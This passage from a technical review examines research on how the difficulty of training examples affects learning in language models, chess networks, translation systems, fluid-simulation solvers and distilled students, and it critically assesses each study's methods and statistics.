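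Most of the evidence comes from MMLU-Pro and BBH, and the smaller collections add little. Kordi and colleagues excluded two collections because their bins held fewer than 55 examples and the models showed no meaningful learning, but the bins in MuSR, which they kept, were only slightly larger. They used the same random seed throughout, so their results do not show how much accuracy would vary between repeated runs.

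Even there, neighbouring bins may share more than difficulty. BBH combines many kinds of task, and one question from its easiest bin asks for the value of "(not True) and True and False". If logic questions like this fill the easy bins and other tasks fill the hard ones, a model trained on an easy bin may do well on the next bin because it was trained on the same kind of task. To tell whether similar difficulty or similar tasks explain the result, a researcher would need to repeat the experiment within a single task.

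Training on MATH's original solutions made every model much worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions written by a Qwen or a Llama model. Problems that these models never solved presumably kept their original solutions. Most of those problems would be in the hard bins, so poor results there could come from the style of the solutions rather than the difficulty of the problems.

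The bins also reflect what is hard for a population of models, not for the learner. Their order is sound on average, since the ranking barely changed when Kordi and colleagues refitted it with a random quarter of the models, and two newer Qwen models from outside the panel also did worse on harder bins. But a learner with 14 billion parameters might already solve most of a middle bin that one with 1 billion mostly fails. The experiment therefore measures the effect of increasing the difference in difficulty between training and test questions on a shared scale, not the effect of training a learner on problems that are hard for it.

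The results of Kordi and colleagues are also hard to compare directly with those of Hase and colleagues, and both could be correct. Hase and colleagues asked whether easy examples help as much as hard ones. Their main model had not been trained to follow instructions, so a few examples of any kind could bring out a lot of ability it already had. Kordi and colleagues asked whether training on one difficulty level beats no further training. Their models already followed instructions, so they had less to gain from a few examples and more to lose from five training passes that changed every weight.

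### The number of training examples

A third possibility is that the best difficulty depends on how much data there is. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) derived that a simple linear classifier should keep the easy examples when data is scarce and the hard ones when it is plentiful. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in language models.

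They first divided three training collections into thirds by the length of the worked solution and fine-tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on each third. The table gives its test accuracy in percent, on mathematics for the first two collections and on MMLU for the third:

| Training collection | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
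| OpenScience | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

No difficulty level was best every time. To find out why, Liu and colleagues varied both the difficulty and the number of training examples. They sorted OpenMath problems into seven groups by solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. From each group they drew training sets of eight sizes, doubling from 1,000 examples to 128,000. They trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and measured average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

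For a training set of any given size, accuracy was highest at an intermediate difficulty, and the best difficulty rose as the set grew. Adding easy data stopped helping sooner than adding harder data. The larger model benefited from a wider range of difficulties.

Solution length is an absolute measure of difficulty, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other measures. The first was the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, which is a relative measure when that model is the learner. The best examples had a loss between 0.6 and 0.8 with little data, and between 1.2 and 1.4 with plenty of data. The second measure was how often a much larger model failed the problem in 32 attempts. The best examples had a failure rate below 25% with little data, and between 25% and 50% with plenty of data. The pattern also held for a Llama model and for science questions.

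### Why more data favours harder examples

To look for the cause, Liu and colleagues used artificial arithmetic problems, whose difficulty they could set exactly by choosing the number of operations. They first trained a model on problems with two to eight operations, then fine-tuned it on problems of a single length and tested it on every length from two to twenty.

After fine-tuning on easy problems, the model did better on easy tests and worse on hard ones. Fine-tuning on a few thousand very hard problems made it worse at every length. Its training loss had levelled off, so it had fitted those problems, but it had not learned a method that worked on new ones. With more hard examples, it began to improve on hard tests.

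The best difficulty also depended on the learner. The best examples for a model initially trained on problems of up to eight operations were harder than the best examples for one initially trained on problems of up to six. Only the starting model differed, so this is good evidence that difficulty in fine-tuning is relative to the learner.

They explain these results as a trade-off between two gaps. The generalization gap is the loss of performance between the training examples and new examples of the same kind. The extrapolation gap is the further loss between that kind of example and the test. They derive an upper limit on the average test loss from a known theorem:

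test loss ≤ training loss + C √((K + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)) + C × D

*n* is the number of training examples and C is the largest possible loss. K measures how far training moves the model from its starting point, and D, between 0 and 1, measures how much the training and test problems differ. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The square-root term, which shrinks as *n* grows, limits the generalization gap. The last term limits the extrapolation gap and does not change with more data of the same kind.

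With invented values, the trade-off is easy to see. Suppose easy data requires little change to the model (K = 100) but differs a lot from the test (D = 0.4), while hard data requires more change (K = 1,000) but resembles the test (D = 0.1). With C set to 1 and δ to 0.05, the two terms add up as follows:

| Training data | 1,000 examples | 128,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65 | 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 |
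| Hard | 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82 | 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 |

The upper limit on the loss is lower for easy data when there are few examples, and lower for hard data when there are many. The theorem does not prove that actual losses follow this pattern. Liu and colleagues point out that it does not imply that harder data has a larger K, and they did not measure K in their models. An upper limit can also be far above the actual loss. The formula makes their explanation precise, but the evidence for that explanation comes from the arithmetic experiments.

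### How far quantity explains the conflict

Hase and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They mostly used between eight and 160 examples, and easy examples should do well when data is scarce. But Liu and colleagues' smallest training set had 1,000 examples, so applying their result to a prompt with ten is a guess. Showing a model examples in a prompt may also work differently from changing its weights.

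The results of Kordi and colleagues agree only partly with those of the arithmetic experiments. Their bins were also small, with between 76 and 1,203 questions, and training on easy questions could again harm performance on hard ones. But training on a few very hard arithmetic problems made the model worse at every level, whereas Kordi and colleagues often saw gains on hard questions after training on hard bins. Their largest bins come from a different collection than their smallest, so their data cannot separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its subject.

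Yang and colleagues found that hard problems helped even with only 2,500 examples. This need not contradict other findings, because even the hard problems in GSM8K may have been easy enough for their model to learn from, and they measured consistency rather than overall accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on the full range of difficulties works best. They removed either the longest or the shortest tenth of the solutions from OpenR1-Math and trained on the rest. Removing the longest solutions gave better results than keeping everything when the training set was small, but worse results when it was large. With large training sets, removing the shortest solutions helped instead. The full range was therefore not always best, although the trimmed sets still covered most of it.

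Sets with the same number of examples can contain very different amounts of text. A thousand solutions from the group with the longest solutions contain at least 16 million tokens, while a thousand from the group with the shortest contain fewer than one million. Training on hard data therefore takes far more computation per example, and some of its advantage in large sets may come from the extra text. The experiments that grouped problems by failure rate do not rule this out, because problems with high failure rates also tend to have longer solutions. A developer with a fixed computing budget might do better to stay with easier examples for longer than the results suggest.

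## Chess and arithmetic problems graded by a series of models

Kordi and colleagues graded their problems with thousands of models unconnected to the learner. Inamdar and colleagues instead rank a few models from weakest to strongest, starting with the learner, and look for problems that separate each model from the one below it. The learner trains first on the problems just above its own level, then on progressively harder ones.

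### Transitional problems

A model series is a set of models, M₀ to Mₙ, ranked by accuracy on a task, with no ties. It can contain different models or one model under different conditions. A problem is transitional at level *k* if every model below level *k* fails it and every model from level *k* up solves it. Here are five invented problems and four models:

| Problem | M₀ | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | Transitional? |
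|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | solves | solves | solves | Yes, level 1 |
| B | fails | fails | solves | solves | Yes, level 2 |
| C | fails | fails | fails | solves | Yes, level 3 |
| D | solves | fails | fails | solves | No |
| E | solves | solves | solves | solves | No |

The weakest model solves problem D, but two stronger ones fail it, so the weak model probably guessed or used a shortcut. Grading each problem by the weakest model that solves it would rate D as very easy. A plain count of successes, like the C-score, would rate D the same as B, since two models solve each. The stricter rule removes D, along with problems that every model solves and problems that no model solves. Most problems with a wrong answer key should be among those that no model solves.

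The rule can also discard sound problems by chance. Suppose each model gets one attempt, M₀ always fails problem A, and each of the other three solves it 90% of the time. All three succeed 73% of the time (0.9 cubed), so the rule would discard about a quarter of such problems. Because it also discards problems on which the models' results don't fit a single ranking, the remaining problems can't show whether models share a ranking in general.

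Inamdar and colleagues compare three training orders. "Level-up" trains the learner on the next level, then on each higher level in turn. "Level-down" goes through the same levels in reverse. The random order draws from all of them at once. Level-up and level-down give every level the same amount of training and never mix levels within a block.

### Three series for arithmetic

The arithmetic experiments use GSM8K and small Qwen2.5 models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Inamdar and colleagues built the series in three ways:

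| Series | Members | Accuracy, weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Models with 0.5, 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters | 38% to over 93% |
| Training checkpoints | Six saved copies of the 1.5-billion model from one training run | 35% to 59% |
| Examples in the prompt | The 1.5-billion model with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples | 36% to 73% |

In the size series, the main learner was the smallest model. Its training required only a record of which problems the larger models had solved, not their solutions, so a developer could build such a series from models whose weights are secret. In the checkpoint series, a fresh copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on problems graded by its own earlier run, which resembles the self-taught score that Hacohen and Weinshall used for images. The prompt series takes the least compute, since it requires neither larger models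 nor a first training run.

Level-up order gave the highest test accuracy in all three series, ahead of random order, level-down order and four baselines: a random sample of the whole training set, and curricula based on problem length, number of reasoning steps and C-score. Level-down did worse than random order in the size and checkpoint series. Each result is an average over five repetitions, with eight attempts at every test problem.

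The advantage was sometimes tiny. When the 0.5-billion model trained on problems graded by its own checkpoints, level-up roughly matched a random sample of the full training set. In one test of the 1.5-billion model with the three larger models, the six training methods scored between 43.4% and 47.9%, and the best two were only 0.1 points apart.

Part of the gain over random order may come from the mixture of levels. In the size series, the four levels held 2,181, 2,113, 693 and 255 problems. A uniform random draw takes about 5% of its problems from the hardest level, while level-up order gives that level a quarter of the training. Level-up and level-down order give each level the same share, so the difference between them is better evidence that order matters.

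The runs were also very short. Inamdar and colleagues list 8 to 15 training steps for each curriculum, with 32 problems per step for the larger learner and 64 for the smaller. Ten steps of 64 come to 640 problems, less than a tenth of GSM8K's training set. Wu and colleagues also saw ordering help image classifiers when runs were short. For the 1.5-billion-parameter learner in the size series, the advantage of level-up order shrank after a few more training steps.

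With the size series, the method kept 5,242 of 6,500 problems (81%), but with the checkpoint series it kept only 2,092 (32%). Results from neighbouring checkpoints often contradict each other, which is rare among models that differ greatly in strength. The learner could probably already solve some of the problems kept with the size series. If it had failed all of them, it could have solved at most the discarded 19% of the pool, but it scored 38% on similar problems.

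Inamdar and colleagues also tried transferring the levels from GSM8K to Orca-Math, a larger set of school word problems, to avoid grading a large collection with every model. They used a separate model to turn each problem into a list of numbers representing its content, then gave each Orca-Math problem the level of the GSM8K problems it most resembled. Level-up order again did best, but only 539 of 5,000 problems matched closely enough to use, and the top two levels had 56 problems each.

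### Chess puzzles one level up

The chess experiments use Maia-2, a neural network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Its playing strength changes with the rating, so one network supplies the whole series of models, in steps of 100 rating points. Inamdar and colleagues had far more data than for arithmetic. They searched about 5.8 million puzzles and a huge set of game positions for transitional problems, and kept 20,000 for each of nine levels. Because the levels are equal in size, random and level-up order use the same mixture of problems, which makes this a cleaner test of order than the arithmetic experiment.

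Level-up order improved accuracy over random order by a relative 9.9% on game positions and 6.0% on puzzles. The absolute gap was about three or four percentage points at each of three training budgets, and level-down order always came last. When the network was trained on game positions and tested on puzzles, level-up order again did best, with 35.5% accuracy. Curricula based on a puzzle's human rating or the length of its solution did about as well as random order, and one based on the number of legal moves did 7.3% worse.

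Each of these curricula had its own test set, chosen with the same difficulty measure as its training data. Inamdar and colleagues therefore tested the transitional curricula on transitional problems, after removing every puzzle that gave inconsistent results. Comparing a curriculum with random order on the same test set is fair, but comparing the gains between difficulty measures is less fair.

Inamdar and colleagues tested relative difficulty most directly in an experiment without a curriculum. For each of nine playing strengths, they trained separate copies of the model, each on puzzles from a single level, and measured how well each copy solved puzzles one level above the model's starting strength. For example, they trained a copy of the 1400-rated model on each level and tested every copy on 1500-level puzzles. Training on 1500-level puzzles worked best. Over ten runs each, training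 on the next level up was the best choice in most of the nine cases and close to the best in the others. The result was similar when five of the models trained on game positions instead.

Inamdar and colleagues connect this result with Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. A simpler explanation is that the best training level was also the level of the test. Kordi and colleagues found that models improve most on problems close in difficulty to their training data, which alone would produce the same result, whatever the learner's starting strength. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train a 1200-rated and a 1600-rated model on each level and test both on 1800-level puzzles. If difficulty relative to the learner matters, the weaker model should gain more from easier puzzles than the stronger one. If only the match with the test matters, training on 1800-level puzzles should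 be best for both.

### Human ratings of the same puzzles

Transitional levels partly agree with human judgements of difficulty. The average human rating of the puzzles rose from 1525 at the lowest level to 1646 at the highest, and the average solution grew from 3.6 to 3.8 moves. When Inamdar and colleagues instead averaged over all the puzzles each model solved, the rating stayed between 1352 and 1360. In arithmetic, problems at higher transitional levels were longer and took more reasoning steps, while the sets of all solved problems showed no such trend in the checkpoint series. The kinds of arithmetic changed little between levels, although people generally find division harder than addition.

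They credit the rule against inconsistent results, but the comparison also favours transitional problems because a strong model solves most of the puzzles that a weak one does. The full sets of puzzles each model solves therefore overlap heavily, and their averages can hardly differ. A fairer comparison would have grouped puzzles by the weakest model that solved them, without requiring every stronger model to solve them too.

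The agreement with human ratings is also modest. The puzzles' average human rating rose by 121 points while the model's rating setting rose by 800. Two puzzles with the same human rating can be several levels apart for Maia-2, which may explain why a curriculum based on human ratings did not help.

### Ten measures in both directions

Other fine-tuning experiments give conflicting results on easy-first order. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), easy-first order beat random order, and hard-first order did worst, though a schedule that adapted to the learner did better still. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* tested three language models fine-tuned on science and trivia questions with three sizes of training budget. In all nine combinations of model and budget, either hard-first order or a fixed mixture with the same total exposure to each level was at least as accurate on hard questions as easy-first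 order.

One possible reason is that these experiments measure difficulty differently. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, tested this by sorting the same 20,000 mathematics problems by ten measures, which they group into five families:

- **Problem difficulty:** the number of reasoning steps, the complexity of the symbols and how hard the question is to understand, all rated by a large Qwen model, plus the learner's success rate.
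- **Surprisal:** how improbable the learner finds the text of its own answers, over the whole answer or token by token.
- **Confidence margin:** the gap between the learner's scores for its two most likely next tokens.
- **Uncertainty:** how widely the learner spreads its probability over possible next tokens, added up over the answer or measured per token.
- **Variability:** *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. It peaks at 0.25 when the learner solves a problem half the time, and falls to 0.09 at success rates of 10% or 90%.

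They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3, Mistral and Llama 3.1, on the problems in ascending and descending order of each measure, and once in random order. They then tested each trained model on 512 problems from each of five collections. That gives 15 comparisons between the two directions for each measure. The table counts how many easy-first order won, for the eight measures with a clear easy end:

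| Measure | Easy-first order begins with | Wins out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol complexity | simplest notation | 11 |
| Surprisal, whole answer | most probable answers | 11 |
| Surprisal, per token | most predictable tokens | 10 |
| Confidence margin | widest gap | 10 |
| Uncertainty, whole answer | least uncertainty | 8 |
| Uncertainty, per token | least uncertainty | 8 |
| Reasoning steps | fewest steps | 6 |
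| Difficulty of understanding | clearest questions | 3 |

Easy-first order won 67 of these 120 comparisons, only slightly more than half. When problems were ordered by the learner's success rate, one direction won ten of 15 comparisons, but the paper's labels leave it unclear whether that direction started with the easiest or the hardest problems. The labels can also be misleading when problems are ordered by confidence margin, because "reverse" order starts with the widest margins, which presumably belong to the problems easiest for the learner.

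The order of the training problems sometimes made a large difference. Llama scored 62.5% on GSM8K after training in random order, 60.4% when problems with few reasoning steps came first, and 70.9% when those with many steps came first. Gemma showed the opposite pattern on MATH, scoring 21.7% with random order, 25.8% with few steps first and 19.5% with many steps first. Jia and colleagues conclude that the best direction depends on the model, the test and the measure.

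Much of this variation could be noise. With 512 test problems, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Scores would also vary between repeated training runs, but Jia and colleagues don't report by how much. They calculate surprisal per token from the average uncertainty per token, so sorting by either should give nearly the same order. Yet with the most uncertain problems first, Llama scored 66.0% on GSM8K under one measure and 56.8% under the other. If two nearly identical orders can differ by nine points, a difference of that size between easy-first and hard-first order is weak evidence that the order matters.

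The comparison with random order is no more reliable, because each model has only one set of random-order scores. For Mistral, 18 of the 20 sorted orders beat random order on ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, including both orders in most of the opposite pairs, but none beat it on MATH. An unusually low random-order score on ASDiv and an unusually high one on MATH would explain this even if order had no effect.

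The variability results matter most for relative difficulty, because the most variable problems are those the learner solves about half the time. Starting with these problems gave better results than leaving them until last in 12 of 15 comparisons. But Mistral's five scores for leaving them until last are identical to its scores for one of the success-rate orders, which looks like a copying error. Without Mistral, starting with them was better in 7 of 10 comparisons.

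Jia and colleagues also trained Llama on one third of the problems at a time and compared the results with training on a random third. The middle third generally gave the best results when problems were sorted by success rate, surprisal per token, confidence margin or variability. The low-to-middle range worked better for easier tests, and the middle-to-high range for harder ones. Liu and colleagues also found an intermediate optimum, but theirs shifted with the amount of data.

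### Scoring usefulness as well as difficulty

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty Is Not Enough*, argue that no measure of difficulty alone can produce a good order. A pretrained model already knows much of what the easiest examples contain, so an easy-first curriculum wastes its early steps. Difficulty also cannot distinguish a hard but informative example from a corrupted one. They therefore score each example by both how hard it is to learn and how much it would help. Selecting transitional problems partly addresses this objection, because it removes problems that every model solves and problems that none can.

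Their method represents every example as a point in space, using a small separate model that places similar texts close together. A cloud of points, μ, stands for what the learner already knows, and another, ν, for the material it should learn. The Wasserstein distance W between two clouds is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. Learning an example *x* shifts μ slightly towards that example's point, giving a new cloud μ + *x*. Jiang and colleagues then define

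difficulty D(*x*) = W(μ + *x*, μ)

utility U(*x*) = W(μ, ν) − W(μ + *x*, ν)

score = D(*x*) / U(*x*).

Difficulty is how far an example moves the cloud, and utility is how much closer it brings the cloud to the target. An example's score is its difficulty divided by its utility, and examples with lower scores come first. For instance, an example with a difficulty of 0.02 and a utility of 0.01 scores 2, while one with a difficulty of 0.05 and a utility of 0.10 scores 0.5. The second example is harder, but it comes first because it has more utility relative to its difficulty.

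This difficulty is only loosely relative to the learner. The cloud μ comes from a sample of the learner's earlier training text or, if that is unavailable, from a substitute collection weighted by the learner's loss. An example could therefore get the same score for two models of different sizes trained on the same text, even if one model solves problems that the other cannot. The fast approximation that Jiang and colleagues use for large collections is also flawed. It takes the absolute value of the utility, so an example that moves the cloud away from the target can score as well as one that moves it closer.

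To keep some variety in each batch, they draw examples at random from a window that starts with the lowest scores and widens steadily. In their main setting for continued pretraining, the window covers half the data a quarter of the way through training and all of it by the halfway point. Unlike the blocks in level-up training, the window mixes newly added examples with any earlier ones the learner has not yet seen.

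In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of mathematical text. With their order, the model reached a given validation loss after 2,000 steps, compared with 2,600 when surprisal was used to put easy text first and 3,000 with random order. The final loss was almost the same as with random order, at 1.4262 against 1.4267. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 33.6%, compared with 32.3% for the surprisal order and 31.7% for random order.

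They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked mathematics solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 problems from MATH and on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Order | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Random | 80.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Easy first, by surprisal | 77.6 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Difficulty and utility | 81.6 | 26.7 | 23.3 |

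The gains over random order are very small, at one problem out of 30 on AIME 2024 and six out of 500 on MATH. The loss from surprisal order is somewhat larger (14 problems on MATH) and supports the warning that easy-first order can do harm.

The experiments provide less support for adding utility. The method differs from surprisal order in its measure of difficulty, its use of the target material and, in the main runs, its widening window. Jiang and colleagues also tested their score in strict order, without the window, and it still gave a lower early loss than surprisal. But they did not test sorting by their difficulty measure alone, so it is unclear how much the utility term adds. The saving in computation is clearer. Scoring the 20 billion tokens took about 6 hours on one GPU, compared with about 576 hours for surprisal, because the method does not run the learner on every example.

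## Changing the share of hard examples in translation, fluid simulation and distillation

Kordi and colleagues recommended training on a range of difficulties but never tested a mixture, and the chess and arithmetic experiments mainly changed the order of the problems. Three studies published between December 2025 and September 2026 kept the number of training examples fixed and changed how difficult they were. In translation, accuracy generally rose with the share of hard examples. In fluid simulation, making a tenth of the examples hard was usually almost enough. In distillation, difficulty made little difference.

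### Translation with a prescribed vocabulary

Translators often have to use particular terms. Spanish-speaking programmers, for example, say "pull request" in English, but a translation system may write "solicitud de extracción". Developers can give the system a glossary along with the text and train it to use the listed terms. Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, point out that many training examples teach the model nothing about following the glossary, because it lists words the model would have chosen anyway.

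To find the useful examples, they had version 2.0 of their translation model, the previous release, translate each one without a glossary. An example was easy if the output contained every prescribed term and hard if it missed at least one. Of about 994,000 examples, 52.5% were hard. The share ranged from 32.4% for German-to-English to 63.7% for Spanish-to-Hungarian.

They then fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model on six different mixtures. Every run used the same 682,431 examples of general translation and related tasks, plus 76,000 glossary examples. Only the share of hard examples among those 76,000 changed. The test used translations from English into German, Spanish and Russian, and none of these language pairs appeared in the glossary training data. The table shows the percentage of 1,589 prescribed terms that each model used correctly:

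| Share of hard examples | German | Spanish | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 78.7 |
| 25% | 90.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 86.7 |
| 50% | 91.0 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 86.3 |
| 75% | 93.0 | 89.9 | 84.3 | 89.2 |
| 100% | 92.3 | 90.9 | 86.2 | 89.9 |
| Random sample | 93.0 | 88.3 | 84.1 | 88.5 |

Going from no hard examples to only hard ones raised average accuracy by 11.2 points. Making a quarter of the examples hard raised it by 8.0 points, or 71% of the full gain. General translation quality, measured by overlap with reference translations, was lowest with no hard examples and nearly the same in all the other mixtures.

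In German, the score was 0.7 points higher with 75% hard examples than with 100%. If German makes up about a third of the test terms, the difference is around four terms, which is too small to show that keeping some easy examples helps.

The random sample also suggests that small differences are unreliable. About 52% of its examples should be hard, averaged over the 19 language pairs in the glossary data, so it should perform much like the 50% mixture. Instead it scored 2.2 points higher on average and 4.5 points higher in Russian. Liao and Melero say the random sample performed as expected for its share of hard examples, but their 50% run does not fit that claim. They trained on each mixture only once, and their confidence intervals account for the choice of test sentences but not for variation between training runs. That variation could explain the 1.3-point advantage of all-hard data over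 the random sample, but probably not the 11.2-point gain.

Some of that gain may come from the number of terms in each example. A model that gets each term right 80% of the time, independently, will get at least one term wrong in 20% of examples with one term but in 59% of examples with four. The hard set therefore probably contains more terms per example. Because the experiment matched the number of examples but not the number of terms, the hard set would also give the learner more practice with glossaries.

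The hard examples here are also only mildly hard. The older model had to translate without a glossary, but the learner sees the right terms in its prompt during training, so it can probably get most hard examples right by reading those terms. This may be why training on only hard examples did no obvious harm, whereas a few thousand very hard arithmetic problems made the model of Liu and colleagues worse at every level. Liao and Melero think the hard examples work by forcing the model to consult the glossary. The Russian results support this explanation, because Russian had the largest gain of the three (15.7 points) although the glossary data contained no Russian.

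### Fluid simulation and the cost of hard examples

Engineers predict how air or water flows by solving the Navier–Stokes equations numerically. This can take a lot of computation, so researchers train neural networks to predict the results faster. The networks learn from simulations that the slower method has to produce first. Training data therefore takes the most computation to produce for the flows where a fast network would be most useful.

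In *Pre-Generating Multi-Difficulty PDE Data for Few-Shot Neural PDE Solvers*, Choudhary, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulations that take little compute could replace most of those that take a lot. They graded the difficulty of two-dimensional flows on three scales. The first was the number of obstacles: none for easy, one for medium, and two to ten for hard. The second was the Reynolds number, which is the speed of the flow times a length scale, divided by the fluid's viscosity. Flows with a higher Reynolds number are usually more complex. Easy flows had values from 100 to 1,000, medium flows from 2,000 to 4,000, and hard flows from 8,000 to 10,000. The third scale combined obstacles and Reynolds number.

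They trained each network on 800 simulations, varied the share of hard ones, and tested only on hard flows. On all three scales, a set with 10% hard simulations gave most of the benefit of using only hard ones, and raising the share beyond about 25% changed little. When the number of obstacles set the difficulty, a 10% share cut the error of Poseidon-B, a network pretrained on a range of physical equations, by about 96% compared with training on easy flows alone. When the Reynolds number set the difficulty, a 10% share cut the error of two networks trained from scratch by about 98% in flows without obstacles, but by only about 6% in flows around several obstacles.

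The test contained only hard flows, so increasing the share of hard simulations also made the training data more like the test. The experiment shows how many simulations of the target kind a network needs, but not whether hard flows are more useful for training in general. Kordi and colleagues' results have the same ambiguity.

The size of the training set may also make the mixtures look better than they are. Choudhary and colleagues chose 800 examples because the error from hard-only training stopped falling at about that number, so the full hard set may have contained more examples than the network needed. But they found a similar pattern for Poseidon-B at other sizes. In a separate experiment, they kept 200 hard simulations and added up to 3,200 easier ones. These generally reduced the error, so the network learned from them. On the combined scale, however, adding too many raised the error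 again.

The case for a mixture here rests on cost. *Breakeven complexity* (2026) writes the up-front cost of a neural solver as

B = C_gen × N_data + C_train

where C_gen is the time needed to generate one simulation, N_data is the number of simulations, and C_train is the time spent on training. Changing the mixture reduces the average C_gen. If a share *h* of the simulations is hard, and an easy one costs a fraction *r* as much as a hard one, generating the mixed set costs *h* + (1 − *h*)*r* times as much as generating the same number of hard simulations.

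Choudhary and colleagues calculate that a set with 10% hard simulations takes 8.9 times less computation to generate than an all-hard set. Counting one hard simulation as one unit, 800 of them cost 800 units and the mixed set costs about 90. The 80 hard simulations account for 80 of those units, leaving about 10 for the 720 easy ones, so an easy simulation costs about 1/73 as much as a hard one. With that ratio, the costs are:

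| Share of hard simulations | Hard | Easy | Total cost (units) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 0 | 800 | none |
| 50% | 400 | 400 | 405 | 2.0 times |
| 25% | 200 | 600 | 208 | 3.8 times |
| 10% | 80 | 720 | 90 | 8.9 times |

Hard simulations account for most of the compute in every mixture. Even if easy simulations took no compute, a set with 10% hard simulations would need at least a tenth of the compute of an equally large all-hard set. Raising the hard share from 10% to 25% more than doubles the compute for a modest improvement. In the detailed results, the lower-compute set recovers most of the benefit of hard-only data, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that it achieves the same error.

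The saving also applies only to generating the data. Training Poseidon-B on 800 simulations took about 19 hours on one GPU. If generating 800 hard simulations took 100 hours, the mixture would cut that to about 11 hours, and the total would fall fourfold, from 119 hours to about 30.

For the same generation time, medium simulations usually reduced error at least as much as easy ones, even though the developer could generate fewer of them. The advantage depended on how much longer they took to generate. Raising the Reynolds number from low to medium added little time, but adding an obstacle added a lot, and for Poseidon-B the simulations with an obstacle gave better results than easy ones only when at least 500,000 seconds (about 139 hours) were available. With enough generation time, using only hard simulations gave the lowest error. Liu and colleagues likewise found that harder examples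 became more useful as the amount of data grew.

### Learning from a teacher's scores

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt at a problem and the teacher scores every token. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, use this signal for each token:

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

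If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is about 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is about −1.61, and training makes it less likely. The final answer does not have to be right, so the student can still learn from a problem it always fails, whereas with GRPO it learns nothing when every attempt fails.

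To test whether difficulty matters, Li and colleagues had each teacher attempt the problems in BigMath, a large mathematics collection, four times. They built three sets of 25,000 problems: those the teacher solved every time, those it never solved, and a random sample. Students trained on the three sets ended with nearly the same accuracy. A wrong answer key can make a sound problem look unsolved, but this would do little harm here because training never uses the answers.

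They also filtered problems by the student's own success rate during training. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics tests for two students:

| Problems kept | 1.5-billion student | 7-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.4 | 52.4 |
| Only those it failed four times out of four | 41.4 | 52.1 |
| Only those it solved four times out of four | 41.4 | 52.2 |
| All except those it solved four times out of four | 42.0 | 52.8 |

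Dropping the problems each student had already mastered gave the best average for both students, but the gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points are small enough to be noise.

Li and colleagues also compared sets that differed more in difficulty. The easy set was GSM8K, and the hard set consisted of problems rated above 8 in DeepMath-103K, which rates difficulty from 1 to 9. Each set had about 8,000 problems, as did a sample from BigMath. Results for the easy and hard sets differed by less than two points, and both recovered more than 80% of the gain from the BigMath sample. But they generally did worse than that sample, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that a wide range of difficulties helps.

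The three sets come from different sources, so they also differ in subject matter and style. The 25,000-problem experiment avoids this by drawing everything from BigMath, and its random sample had no clear advantage over the easy or hard set. BigMath's lead is therefore more likely due to its variety of topics than to its range of difficulties.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, found a larger effect when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on a single problem. They classed a problem as easy if the average success rate of the student and the teacher, with 16 attempts each, was above 90%, and as hard if it was below 10%. The student's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 42.4% before training to between 48.0% and 49.3% after training on any one of eight easy problems, and to between 50.2% and 51.7% after training on any one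 of eight hard problems.

Training on one hard problem probably works better than training on an easy one because the student writes longer attempts at it, so the teacher scores more tokens. When Hou and colleagues cut off every attempt at 1,024 tokens, the hard problem's advantage shrank from 3.9 points to 0.5. In a similar test with a limit of 2,048 tokens, a hard problem went from 2.4 points ahead of a medium one to 0.9 points behind. Training on thousands of different problems may supply enough long attempts at any difficulty level, which would explain why Li and colleagues saw almost no effect.

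### When an absolute measure is enough

In the fluid study, the physical setup determined the difficulty, and Choudhary and colleagues chose the levels by how long the numerical solver took, not by which flows each network predicted poorly. This absolute measure was good enough for their purpose. The developer knows which flows the network must eventually handle, and a simulation takes the same time whichever network will learn from it. A relative measure based on the network's error would also require the developer to run the slow simulation before checking the network's prediction against it, when the aim is to avoid slow simulations. The developer still needs to test each network to find out how many hard simulations are enough.

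Different distillation experiments used the teacher, the student or the ratings in a published collection to judge difficulty. The resulting choice of problems had little effect on accuracy when the student trained on thousands of them, so a rough absolute measure would probably do. A relative measure also takes work to keep up to date as the student improves. In *PACED* (2026), a distillation method that concentrates on problems with middling success rates, the share of problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter student solved more than 80% of the time rose from 32% to 74% over 300 training steps.

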